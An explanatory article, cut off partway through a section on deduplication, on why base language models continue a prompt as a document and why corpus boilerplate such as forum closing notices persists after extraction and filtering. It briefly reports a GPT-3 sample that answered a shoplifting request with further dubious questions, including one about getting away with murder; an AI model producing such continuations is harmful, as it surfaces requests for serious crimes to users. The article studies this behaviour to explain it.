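# Why a base language model continues a document instead of answering, and why forum boilerplate turns up in its replies

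## What does a raw next-word predictor do when it is asked a question?

A base language model predicts how a piece of text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it copied from the web. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their chat assistants on top of base models, but a base model by itself behaves quite differently. Given a question, it may write an answer, but it may also write several more questions, continue in the voice of the person who asked, or produce the notice that forum software puts under a closed thread.

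OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives a well-known example. It compares GPT-3, a base model from 2020, with InstructGPT, a further-trained version that had just replaced it as the default model for OpenAI's customers. One prompt (the text a person gives the model to extend) asked for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. In the published sample, GPT-3 responded with four more requests to explain something to a six-year-old: the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote a sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

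The sample is still a good introduction to the subject because its output is so orderly, though few people now encounter a model like GPT-3 in a product. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*, Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, described GPT-3 as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The article is slightly wrong to describe GPT-3 as explaining gravity and relativity to the child, since it only wrote a list of requests. A web page with one such request could well contain more of them, as a worksheet would, and the output is a good continuation of a worksheet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind the announcement, traces the mismatch to the training objective, because predicting the next bit of a web page is a different goal from following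 a user's instructions.

### How the predictor works

A language model predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Software splits all text into tokens before it reaches the model. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. The question "How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan?" is about a dozen tokens long. The documents a model learns from are its *corpus*.

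*Pretraining* is the first and longest phase of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, describes it as learning to predict what comes next from the opening part of a document, such as a book, a news article, some code or a conversation on a web forum. A *base model* is a model that has been through only pretraining.

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), the model reads "Thanks for all the" and gives some probability to "fish" as the next word and some to every other word. In pretraining, the real next token is known because the document already exists, so the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability next time. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability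 the model gave to the real token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over an enormous number of tokens.

Predictions for single tokens add up to a prediction for a whole text. In the notation of Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) is the probability of a sequence of n tokens, and P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) is the probability of the last one given all those before it. The rules of probability connect the two:

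P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When a model extends a prompt, the prompt's tokens are fixed and the product runs over only the new tokens. The result is the probability of one particular *continuation*, the text that follows the prompt. The formula has no term for whether the continuation is true or useful. Truth and usefulness can affect the probability only to the extent that true and useful text tends to come next in documents of that sort.

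Software generates text by running the predictor in a loop. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) describe this process as a tree. The prompt is the root, every partial text is a node, and each possible next token is a branch leading out of it. Each generated text is a single path from the root to a leaf. Since the probabilities at each node depend on the whole path so far, an early choice can determine what kind of text follows. If the first new token after a question is the "A" of an "A:", an answer will probably follow. If it is the bullet of a list, other questions become much more likely.

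The loop needs a rule for picking the token. *Sampling* draws it at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. In the experiments of *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), two older base models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, got stuck in repetitive loops under greedy decoding unless the researchers added a penalty.

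There is also a setting between the two, the *temperature*, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely. With three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Ouyang and colleagues used that temperature for the additional GPT-3 samples in their appendix, because GPT-3 did poorly at high temperatures. The choice of token is still partly random at 0.7, so the same question can get an answer in one run and a list of exercises in the next.

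### A question as the start of a document

A language model is trained on many separate documents and needs some sign of where one ends and the next begins. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes training on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Many documents are shorter than that, so the developers packed several into one sequence, where a recipe might come directly before a court ruling. They separated the documents only with a special *end-of-text token*, relying on it to signal that the text before it was unrelated to the text after it.

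That token marks the edge of a document. No comparable token separates a user's text from an assistant's, or a request from its reply. Labels such as "Q:" and "A:" do occur in web text, and a model learns what usually follows them, but they are ordinary text, and many questions on the web appear without them. When someone types a question into a base model, the input contains only the question, perhaps a dozen tokens, and not the person's expectation of a reply. The model predicts what might come next in a document that begins with those tokens.

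The same arrangement determines where the output stops. In the scheme of Cheng and colleagues, a run ends when the model produces the end token, though in practice the software also sets a maximum length. A base model has learned to produce that token where documents end, which need not be where an answer ends. In the 2026 experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia, each prompt put the request after the label "Question:" and finished with "Answer:", a strong hint about what should come next. The models often answered and then wrote further questions and answers of their own. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* therefore cuts a base model's output just before the first new line that opens with a question label. The chat models in the same experiments did not need this cut.

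### Four ways to go on from one question

The four continuations below show what a base model might write if given the question about the rusty pan with no other text. They are invented for illustration, but each could plausibly come next on some web page.

The question might be one entry in a list, such as the index of a cookery site's help pages:

> How do I season a new pan?
> Can I use soap on cast iron?
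> Why is my pan sticky after seasoning?

It might be the first line of a forum post, in which case the person asking has more to say:

> Picked it up at a yard sale last weekend and the whole inside is orange. My grandmother swore by salt and half a potato but I tried that and it just went grey. Don't want to ruin it. Any ideas? Thanks in advance

It might be the heading of an advice column, with the advice underneath:

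> Scrub the rust off with steel wool and warm soapy water. Dry the pan at once, rub a very thin coat of oil over it, and bake it upside down in a hot oven for an hour.

Or it might be the title of an old forum thread that somebody has since closed:

> Steel wool and then re-season it, worked for me.
>
> This thread is more than 180 days old and is no longer open for replies. Please start a new topic.

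Only the advice column would satisfy the person with the pan. The closed thread contains a usable tip, but follows it with a notice about a thread the person never opened. All four continuations are plausible predictions, and a model that could produce only the advice would be worse at predicting web text. Their plausibility doesn't explain how probable each one is, or why the model so often produces something other than an answer.

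Real samples from GPT-3 are similar. Ouyang and colleagues published several, generated without any added text to steer the model towards answering. They chose many of the prompts to illustrate a point, though they did not select among the outputs, so the samples are evidence of what GPT-3 would do but provide little evidence of how often it would do it.

The continuations are often lists. A request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog produced three more story assignments, also in French. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 began with a closing quotation mark, as though the prompt were a quoted line in an article, then wrote a bulleted list of other dubious questions, including one about getting away with murder. A prompt that defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word produced three more vocabulary exercises,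 each with its own definition.

In another case, GPT-3 continued the text in the prompt and ignored the instruction. Asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, it wrote the recipe's next step, baking the dish at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. The recipe in the prompt had stopped just before the baking, so this was a reasonable continuation. It is similar to the forum post about the yard sale, where the model also continues what the asker was writing.

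GPT-3 also gave direct answers, which are one kind of likely text but are not necessarily correct. Given a news article on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg followed by three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers, as in a reading-comprehension exercise. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrongly answered that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and so pulls the cannonball in.

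In one sample from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt asked for the purpose of a list called C in a short piece of code, and GPT-3 continued with four options lettered A to D, as in an exam. They add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time, so the sample doesn't show that it lacked the ability. Pretraining can supply much of that ability, since predicting text well often takes knowledge of its subject. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue properly only if it has learned how long multiplication works. When a base model leaves a question unanswered, it may simply have continued a document in which no answer came next.

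### Why chat products behave differently

Most readers know language models through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which nearly always reply to a question. The models in those products began as base models and then went through *post-training*, the further training that turns a predictor of documents into an assistant. Base models are still used, mostly by researchers and developers. Some are free to download, including the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

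Chat models tend to make roughly the reverse of the base model's mistake, responding to a text when the task is to continue it. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) had models continue existing texts from their openings, to build collections of machine-written English and Czech for comparison with human writing. The researchers gave the base models only the opening, but they had to tell the chat models explicitly to continue the text in the same manner and style. Without that instruction, the chat models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it.

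A chat product also changes the model's input by placing the user's words inside a transcript, with markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then continues the transcript from that point. Marks and colleagues describe today's assistants as models that complete the assistant's part of a written dialogue. A person who types the rust question straight into a base model supplies no transcript, so the model may still continue it as a worksheet, a yard-sale shopper's request for help, or a thread that closed years ago.

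## Why is an answer often not the likeliest next text?

The cast-iron question has many plausible continuations, and pretraining pushes the probabilities a model gives them towards their frequencies in the training text. If pages that open with a bare question usually continue with something other than an answer, a well-trained base model will usually do the same, even when it could have answered correctly.

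### The loss and its minimum

The average of the logarithmic pretraining penalty over the whole corpus is the *cross-entropy loss*. Take one prompt that occurs many times in the corpus. Let q(x) be the fraction of those occurrences where the token x comes next, and let p(x) be the model's probability for x. The average loss at that point in the text is

L = −Σ q(x) ln p(x)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

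Suppose a question appears on 100 pages, with an answer directly below it on 30 and something else on the other 70, and treat each outcome as a single token. A model that gives the answer a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 increases the average loss to 0.69, and raising it to 0.9 increases it to 1.64, because the added loss on the 70 pages outweighs the reduction on the 30. The average loss is lowest at 0.3, the fraction of pages where an answer follows the question.

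To see why, split the loss in two:

L = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

The term −Σ q(x) ln q(x) is the entropy of the corpus at that point, which training cannot change. The other term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the corpus's frequencies. It is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = p(x)/q(x) and summing over the tokens that do occur gives

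Σ q(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0

and the divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed. It reaches zero only when p(x) equals q(x) for every token. In the example the entropy is 0.61, and the model that leans towards answering adds a divergence of 1.03.

Like the formula for a continuation's probability, the loss doesn't measure helpfulness. Each token in a page of unanswered questions counts as much as each token in a page of expert advice. In *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on what this kind of training produces, the pseudonymous researcher janus therefore objects to treating GPT models as oracles. Such a model may answer a question in its prompt, janus writes, but "it isn't specifically trained to give answers in the first place".

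A network's prediction for a question depends on more than how often each continuation followed that exact question in the corpus. Few questions of a dozen tokens occur more than a handful of times, and the exact wording about the pan may not occur at all. If a question occurred once, a network that matched the raw counts perfectly would always reproduce the continuation that followed it. In practice, a network uses the same weights for every context, so training on other questions about rust, pans and cleaning also affects its prediction for the pan question. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution that its training text came from, which is more accurate than describing it as a table of counts.

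By the chain rule, a model that matched the corpus frequencies at every token would also match them for whole continuations. Sampling from it at a temperature of 1 would then produce answers exactly as often as they follow such questions in the corpus. Greedy decoding and low temperatures break this match.

### A mixture over kinds of document

A page that begins "How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan?" could be of several kinds, and the prompt does not reveal which. Sort all such pages into kinds, so that each page belongs to exactly one. The rules of probability then give

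P(next | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(next | kind, prompt)

where the sum runs over the kinds. P(kind | prompt) is the share of each kind among pages that begin this way, and P(next | kind, prompt) is the chance of a particular continuation on a page of that kind. Statisticians call a sum like this a *mixture*.

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the formula works.

| Kind of document | Share of pages | Chance that a direct answer follows | Product |
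|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.0875 |
| List of questions | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0060 |
| Article | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.0900 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.1350 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3185 |

The chance of a direct answer is about 0.32, so roughly two samples in three would begin with something else. Forum threads have a low rate of direct answers because the person asking usually has more to say before anyone replies. An answer may still be the most common single outcome, since on these numbers it is slightly ahead of a list that continues as a list (0.29) and a forum thread that goes on without an answer (0.26).

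Suppose the prompt now has an added line containing only the label "A:", and that this label comes next on 1% of the forum threads, 1% of the lists, 2% of the articles and 60% of the question-and-answer pages. By Bayes' rule, the new share of each kind of page is its old share times the chance of the label on that kind, divided by the sum of these products, which is 0.1005.

| Kind of document | Old share | Chance of "A:" | New share | New share × chance of an answer |
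|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| List of questions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Article | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.896 | 0.806 |

The chance of a direct answer rises to about 0.83. The whole increase comes from the question-and-answer page's share rising from 0.15 to 0.90, because the calculation keeps the chance of an answer within each kind of page fixed. This simplification makes the figure too low, since even in a forum thread the label "A:" would nearly always introduce an answer.

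The same updating applies to the model's own output. Suppose the first line it samples is another question, and that a second question comes next on 95% of the list pages but only 3% of the others (these figures are also invented). The share of lists then rises from 0.30 to 0.93. Because of that one draw, the model will probably go on writing worksheet questions.

Training does little to remove the initial uncertainty, because uncertainty about the kind of page adds very little to the loss over a whole document. Suppose a page turns out to be a question-and-answer page, a kind with a starting share of 0.15. The mixture gives the rest of the page at least 0.15 times the probability that a predictor told the kind in advance would give it. The total extra loss is therefore at most −ln 0.15, or about 1.9, for a page of any length. Over 1,000 tokens that is less than 0.002 per token. *The Mystery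 of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of the same form, log(N)/τ, for a mixture of N components and a context of τ tokens. Almost all of the extra loss falls near the start of the document, where there is the least evidence about the kind of page. A base model given a bare question is predicting from that point.

### Knowing an answer and predicting one

For a base model to give a correct answer, two things have to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

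P(correct answer) = P(an answer comes next) × P(it is correct | an answer comes next)

A hypothetical model is right about rust 95% of the time when it answers. It gives a correct answer in about 30% of samples when prompted with the question alone, and in about 79% when "A:" is added. The label contains no information about rust, but it makes the model answer more often. A tester who used only the bare question and scored every non-answer as a failure would wrongly conclude that the model knew little about rust.

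Correctness also depends on what kind of text the model is predicting. Andreas discusses an experiment by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans with TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong, many of them about urban legends and popular misunderstandings. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. This is expected given the loss, because a model that predicts web text better also predicts popular mistakes better.

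Lin and colleagues then changed the prompt. One version attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, and included truthful answers to unrelated questions, which raised the share of truthful answers to 58%. With another version, which contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the share fell below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions, so the models must already have contained some of the information they failed to use under the ordinary prompt. Missing information may still explain some of the failures, because 42% of the answers remained untruthful with the professor prompt.

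*Simulators* makes a similar argument. The training text includes fiction, rumours and confident errors, and a model that could only write true sentences would predict these other kinds of text badly. The essay concludes that a base model's score on a set of questions does not show the limit of its ability, because another prompt might produce better answers. This is a fair warning about low scores, but the same reasoning can excuse any failure. It can be tested only when somebody finds a better prompt, as Lin and colleagues did for part of their question set.

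### Inferring an author and a setting

The kinds in the worked example are crude, because two forum threads about rust can differ in who is writing, what they believe and what they want, and each of these affects the next sentence. Andreas argues that a good predictor of text must infer something about the author. In his example, a text contains the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe rutabagas are sentient, so to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else such a person might believe.

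Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia in which each article was a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. When he sampled new articles from it, 31% were consistent with the first type of author and 33% with the second, while 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. This is close to the even split in the training data. Most of the network's articles did not contradict themselves, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does.

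A simple linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network generated statements matching that type 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the type of author, and this representation affected the text it generated.

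Andreas cites a similar result for real text, a 2017 study in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted the positive or negative rating with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

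In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes an informal test on a much larger model, the base version of GPT-4. Given only the text of comments from an online discussion, the model assigned a probability of about 92% to the right name when the author was gwern, a prolific writer on AI, and about 6% when it was the researcher Beth Barnes. Jacob Pfau replied that gwern was a particularly easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the forum LessWrong. Two authors are a tiny sample, but the difference is what one would expect if the model's ability to identify an author depends on how much of that author's writing it has trained on.

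*Simulators* calls the model the simulator and the people and processes that appear in its text *simulacra*. The person with the rusty pan, the neighbour who recommends steel wool and the moderator who closes the thread would all be simulacra, and any of them can appear or drop out as the text goes on. (Marks and colleagues' account of chat assistants, the persona selection model, starts from the same idea.) Andreas adds that real corpora also include text from automated processes, which has no intention behind it. Forum software is one such process, so it can be a simulacrum too, and its output is part of the training text just as people's posts are.

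The inference often fails. Andreas gives a sample from a further-trained version of GPT-3 that began, "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died." The model repeated the sentence and then explained that the mother had always made grilled cheese for the narrator when the narrator was a child. Each sentence is fluent, but no coherent author could have meant them together. Andreas claims only that the models of his time inferred partial and approximate versions of an author's beliefs and goals. All his evidence comes from English.

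The bare rust question gives few clues about what kind of document it comes from. Missing capitals or a mention of a yard sale would point to a forum, but a tidy, correctly punctuated question could about equally well be an article heading, a list entry or a thread title.

### Does a trained network really work this way?

The mixture formula holds for the corpus by arithmetic, but researchers disagree about whether a trained network computes anything like it. Most research on this question concerns *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its internal numbers.

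Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography tends to stay a biography, so a model that works out from the early sentences what it is reading will predict the later ones better. A prompt can then exploit the same skill. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues write the prediction as

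P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

which is the formula for the rust question with "concept" in place of "kind" and an integral in place of a sum. In their theory, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of those moves.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that the right concept becomes more probable than the wrong ones as examples accumulate. After n examples, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one has the form exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's share shrinks exponentially. The label "A:" had the same effect on a small scale when it multiplied the odds of a question-and-answer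 page against a forum thread by 60. Another independent cue of equal strength would multiply them by 60 again.

The difficult part of the proof is that prompts do not look like training documents. In a biography, "German" might be followed by an occupation but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is misleading evidence. The theorem requires the information within each example to outweigh the error from the joins, which is easier when the examples are longer. It also assumes that the right concept is among those in the training data and that the model fits the training distribution exactly.

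No real network meets that last assumption, so Xie and colleagues trained several on synthetic text. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts and tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When all the training documents came from a single concept, leaving no kind of document to infer, additional examples did not help. In-context learning also failed when the training text had random transitions and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

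The networks inferred the concept imperfectly. In one setting, with a vocabulary of 50 and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer *transformer* (the type of network behind GPT-3) was right 60% of the time and a 16-layer one 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96%. A network with full knowledge of the concept could have scored 100%. The LSTM's loss on held-out documents was slightly worse than the larger transformer's, at 1.35 against 1.33, so the average loss is a poor guide to how well a network infers the concept. This fits with uncertainty about the concept adding little to the loss over a whole document. Reordering four examples changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

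Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, make the most direct case against the account. They study data whose order is irrelevant, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. After seeing the results of 50 patients out of 100, a Bayesian predictor that treats the order as irrelevant must give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. Its forecast for a patient must also stay the same, on average, if it first fills in other patients' missing results with its own guesses, because those guesses contain no new information. This requirement is called the *martingale property*.

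Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments on simple synthetic data. The property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

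The result is strong evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which the model treats the data as independent draws from a fixed source. It is weaker evidence against inference over kinds of document. Order matters in nearly all web text, since an answer comes after its question and a closing notice comes after the replies. A Bayesian predictor trained on such text would keep some probability on kinds where later items differ from earlier ones, so its forecasts for patients 51 and 100 could legitimately differ. But after enough patients in no particular order, a good Bayesian predictor should have settled on a kind where order is irrelevant, provided its training text included one. Continued drift after that would be an error in the model's approximation of Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests separately for each task whether a language model's predictions before and after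 it sees examples are consistent with Bayesian inference.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measure how good the approximation can get by training small transformers on artificial sequences for which they can compute the exact Bayesian prediction. They prove that this prediction uniquely minimizes the training loss. Their proof applies the argument given above for frequencies to a predictor that is given the families of sources that exist but not which one produced the current sequence.

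Their closest counterpart to a web corpus is a mixture of three families, with each training sequence drawn from one at random. Neither the transformer nor the Bayesian predictor is given the family a sequence came from. After four tokens of a new sequence, the two-layer transformers in two runs were about 0.02 bits per token away from the exact prediction (a bit is about 0.69 in the units used above). Four-layer transformers with the same training data were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits. Small networks did much worse when the useful structure was hidden. In one such task, two-layer transformers did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the structure, while eight-layer ones with more training nearly matched the optimum.

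In another test, Feder and Urbanke took a transformer trained on one family of sequences and gave it sequences with the symbols scrambled, so that they fell outside the family. From the family alone, they predicted that a Bayesian predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per token however much of the sequence it saw. The transformer lost 2.309. The failures on unfamiliar data that critics point to can therefore occur even when a transformer is a nearly exact Bayesian predictor over its training data, because the exact predictor also does badly on unfamiliar data. Xie and colleagues' networks may have failed on unseen concepts for the same reason.

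*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reviews experiments by Reuter and colleagues, whose transformers often matched or came close to full Bayesian calculations on synthetic and real data. They trained the transformers for that purpose, so the result shows what the architecture can do, not what it learns from web text. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) points out that much of the earlier theory included no numerical checks, and proposes tests where researchers can compare a network's implied probability for each class of source with the exact value. Choosing between classes, such as forum threads and question-and-answer pages, is harder than fitting one, because the predictor has to average over every possible setting within each class.

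Exact comparisons like these need a source whose true probabilities researchers can calculate. Nobody can calculate those for the web, so nobody knows how far a commercial base model's prediction for the rust question is from the ideal one. Researchers can still observe whether predictions move in the right direction when the prompt changes, as they did when Lin and colleagues attributed the answers to a careful professor.

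## How does boilerplate get into the training text, and how much is there?

The notice at the bottom of the closed thread about the pan is a likely continuation only because base models train on pages where forum software has printed such notices. *Boilerplate* is fixed text that repeats across many pages regardless of their subject, such as login banners, copyright lines and bot signatures. A *moderation notice* is boilerplate from a forum's moderators or their software, such as a message that a thread is closed or a post has been removed. People who build corpora try to remove boilerplate before training, but each stage of cleaning misses some.

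### The parts of a forum page

Suppose a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, reaches the old thread about the pan. The table shows the text of this invented page from top to bottom. The question on the page is the full yard-sale post from the earlier example, which the table shortens to fit.

| Part | Text | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Home > Forums > Cookware | Every page of the board |
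| Login banner | Please log in or register to post. Registering takes only a few moments. | Every page of the site |
| Rules | Read the forum rules before you post. | Every thread |
| Title | How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan? | Nowhere |
| Name line | yardsale_kay, 14 posts | Above all of Kay's posts |
| Question | Picked it up at a yard sale … Any ideas? Thanks in advance | Nowhere |
| Signature | Life is too short for non-stick. | Below all of Kay's posts |
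| Bot comment | I am a bot and cannot read replies. Please contact the moderators with any questions. | Most threads |
| Reply | Steel wool and then re-season it, worked for me. | Nowhere |
| Closing notice | This thread is more than 180 days old and is no longer open for replies. Please start a new topic. | Every old thread |
| Footer | Contact us, Privacy, Back to top | Every page of the site |

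Only the title, the question and the reply are unique to this thread. Together they come to about 300 characters, less than half of the page. Kay wrote the signature herself, but the software pastes it under everything she posts, so it repeats like boilerplate in a corpus.

### From web page to plain text

Most large web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website crawls that goes back to 2008. Its WARC files contain each page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. Its WET files contain plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the HTML. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) describes the WET files as poor in quality, with a lot of menu and footer text. But they are much easier to download and process, so most earlier projects used them, including GPT-3's. A WET version of the rust page would probably contain all eleven parts.

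A builder who starts from the HTML can run an *extractor*, a program meant to keep a page's main content and drop the rest. For The Pile, an 825 GiB English corpus from the research group EleutherAI, Gao and colleagues considered five extractors and chose jusText after looking at samples of their output. It discarded more text than many of the others, but Common Crawl is so large that they could accept the loss. Another extractor, Trafilatura, preserved tables and page structure better but left too much boilerplate.

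jusText judges each block of text by features such as its length, the share of it that is link text, and the number of common function words in it. The menu and footer of the rust page do badly on all of these. The login banner and the closing notice consist of ordinary sentences, and by the same measures they look much like a short post.

Extractors can also remove too much. OpenWebText2, another component of The Pile, used an extractor called Newspaper, which looks for the article on a page. A discussion thread has no article, so Newspaper sometimes keeps one post and drops the rest.

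Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent attempt to remove boilerplate in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. HPLT v2 covers 193 languages and draws on 4.5 petabytes of crawls from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Its builders switched to Trafilatura because it removed boilerplate better than their previous tool. They turned off Trafilatura's option to include comments and its simple fallback method, which leaves most boilerplate in place. The extracted text was 75 times smaller than the original crawls. When they listed the most frequent phrases, they still found a "substantial amount" of boilerplate, particularly from Wikipedia and blogging platforms.

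One team rejected Trafilatura for keeping boilerplate and another adopted it for removing boilerplate, but they compared it with different tools, and Burchell and colleagues chose strict settings. Neither team measured how much boilerplate a given extractor leaves on a fixed set of forum pages, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) surveys recent corpora and finds that other builders have mostly chosen extractors for speed and for the amount of text they yield. The builders of DCLM, an open corpus, picked Resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than Trafilatura with the same benchmark results, although it kept about 10% more text. Nemotron-CC's builders picked jusText because it gave them 28.6% more high-quality tokens, which is surprising because Gao and colleagues chose the same program knowing that it discarded a lot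 of text.

Freeburg also cites two measurements of how extraction affects the finished model's test scores. Models trained on AICC, which uses a language model to parse the HTML, scored 1.08 percentage points higher than models trained on Trafilatura's text, averaged across thirteen benchmarks. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, the choice of extractor alone changed scores on WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables, by up to ten points. These results give builders a good reason to care about extraction, but a higher test score doesn't show that a model has stopped adding phrases like "Please start a new topic" to its answers.

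### Filters for lines and pages

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the best-known attempt to clean the text within each page. Google researchers built it from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl to train the T5 model. They applied simple rules to each line of the WET text. The main rule, which Freeburg quotes, kept only lines "that ended in a terminal punctuation mark". Another removed lines containing the word "javascript", which are often requests to turn on JavaScript.

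On the rust page, these two rules would leave this:

> Please log in or register to post. Registering takes only a few moments.
>
> Read the forum rules before you post.
>
> How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan?
>
> Life is too short for non-stick.
>
> I am a bot and cannot read replies. Please contact the moderators with any questions.
>
> Steel wool and then re-season it, worked for me.
>
> This thread is more than 180 days old and is no longer open for replies. Please start a new topic.

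The menu, the name line and the footer are gone, as the builders intended, but so is Kay's post. It was a single line that ended with "Thanks in advance" and no full stop, so the punctuation rule removed all of it. People often leave off the last full stop in forum posts. The closing notice was written with one, and the software reproduces it every time, so a punctuation rule is more likely to keep the notice than a person's post.

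Gao and colleagues call C4's rules "too aggressive", but they also think that filtering whole documents is too weak a remedy for WET text, because much of the boilerplate sits inside pages that are otherwise worth having. Their own answer was to use better extraction first and then filter whole pages. They trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They then applied a rule from GPT-3's builders that keeps pages partly at random. With their settings, a page with a score of s, between 0 and 1, stays in the corpus with probability

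1 / (2 − s)³

The filter always keeps a page that scores 1 and has a one-in-eight chance of keeping a page that scores 0. It kept about 24% of the pages. The classifier scores each page as a whole, so if the filter keeps the rust thread, it also keeps the thread's closing notice.

The cleaning stage of HPLT v2 works the same way. After extraction, Burchell and colleagues repaired the character encoding but otherwise left each document's text alone, and kept or discarded it whole. One of their filters drops documents shorter than 500 characters, so a short thread can survive only because its boilerplate was left in. If an extractor removed all the boilerplate from the rust page, the remaining 300 characters would be too few and the filter would drop the thread. If it left in the banner, the rules, the signature, the bot comment and the notice, the page would have about 620 characters and pass.

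### Why deduplication lets notices through

*Deduplication* removes repeated documents or passages from a corpus before training. The usual method compares whole documents, so it doesn't remove a boilerplate notice that is repeated across otherwise different forum threads.

The simplest version looks for documents with exactly the same text. Changing one character is enough to escape it. To catch near-copies as well, builders split each document into short overlapping word sequences and compare the two sets. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either:

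J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

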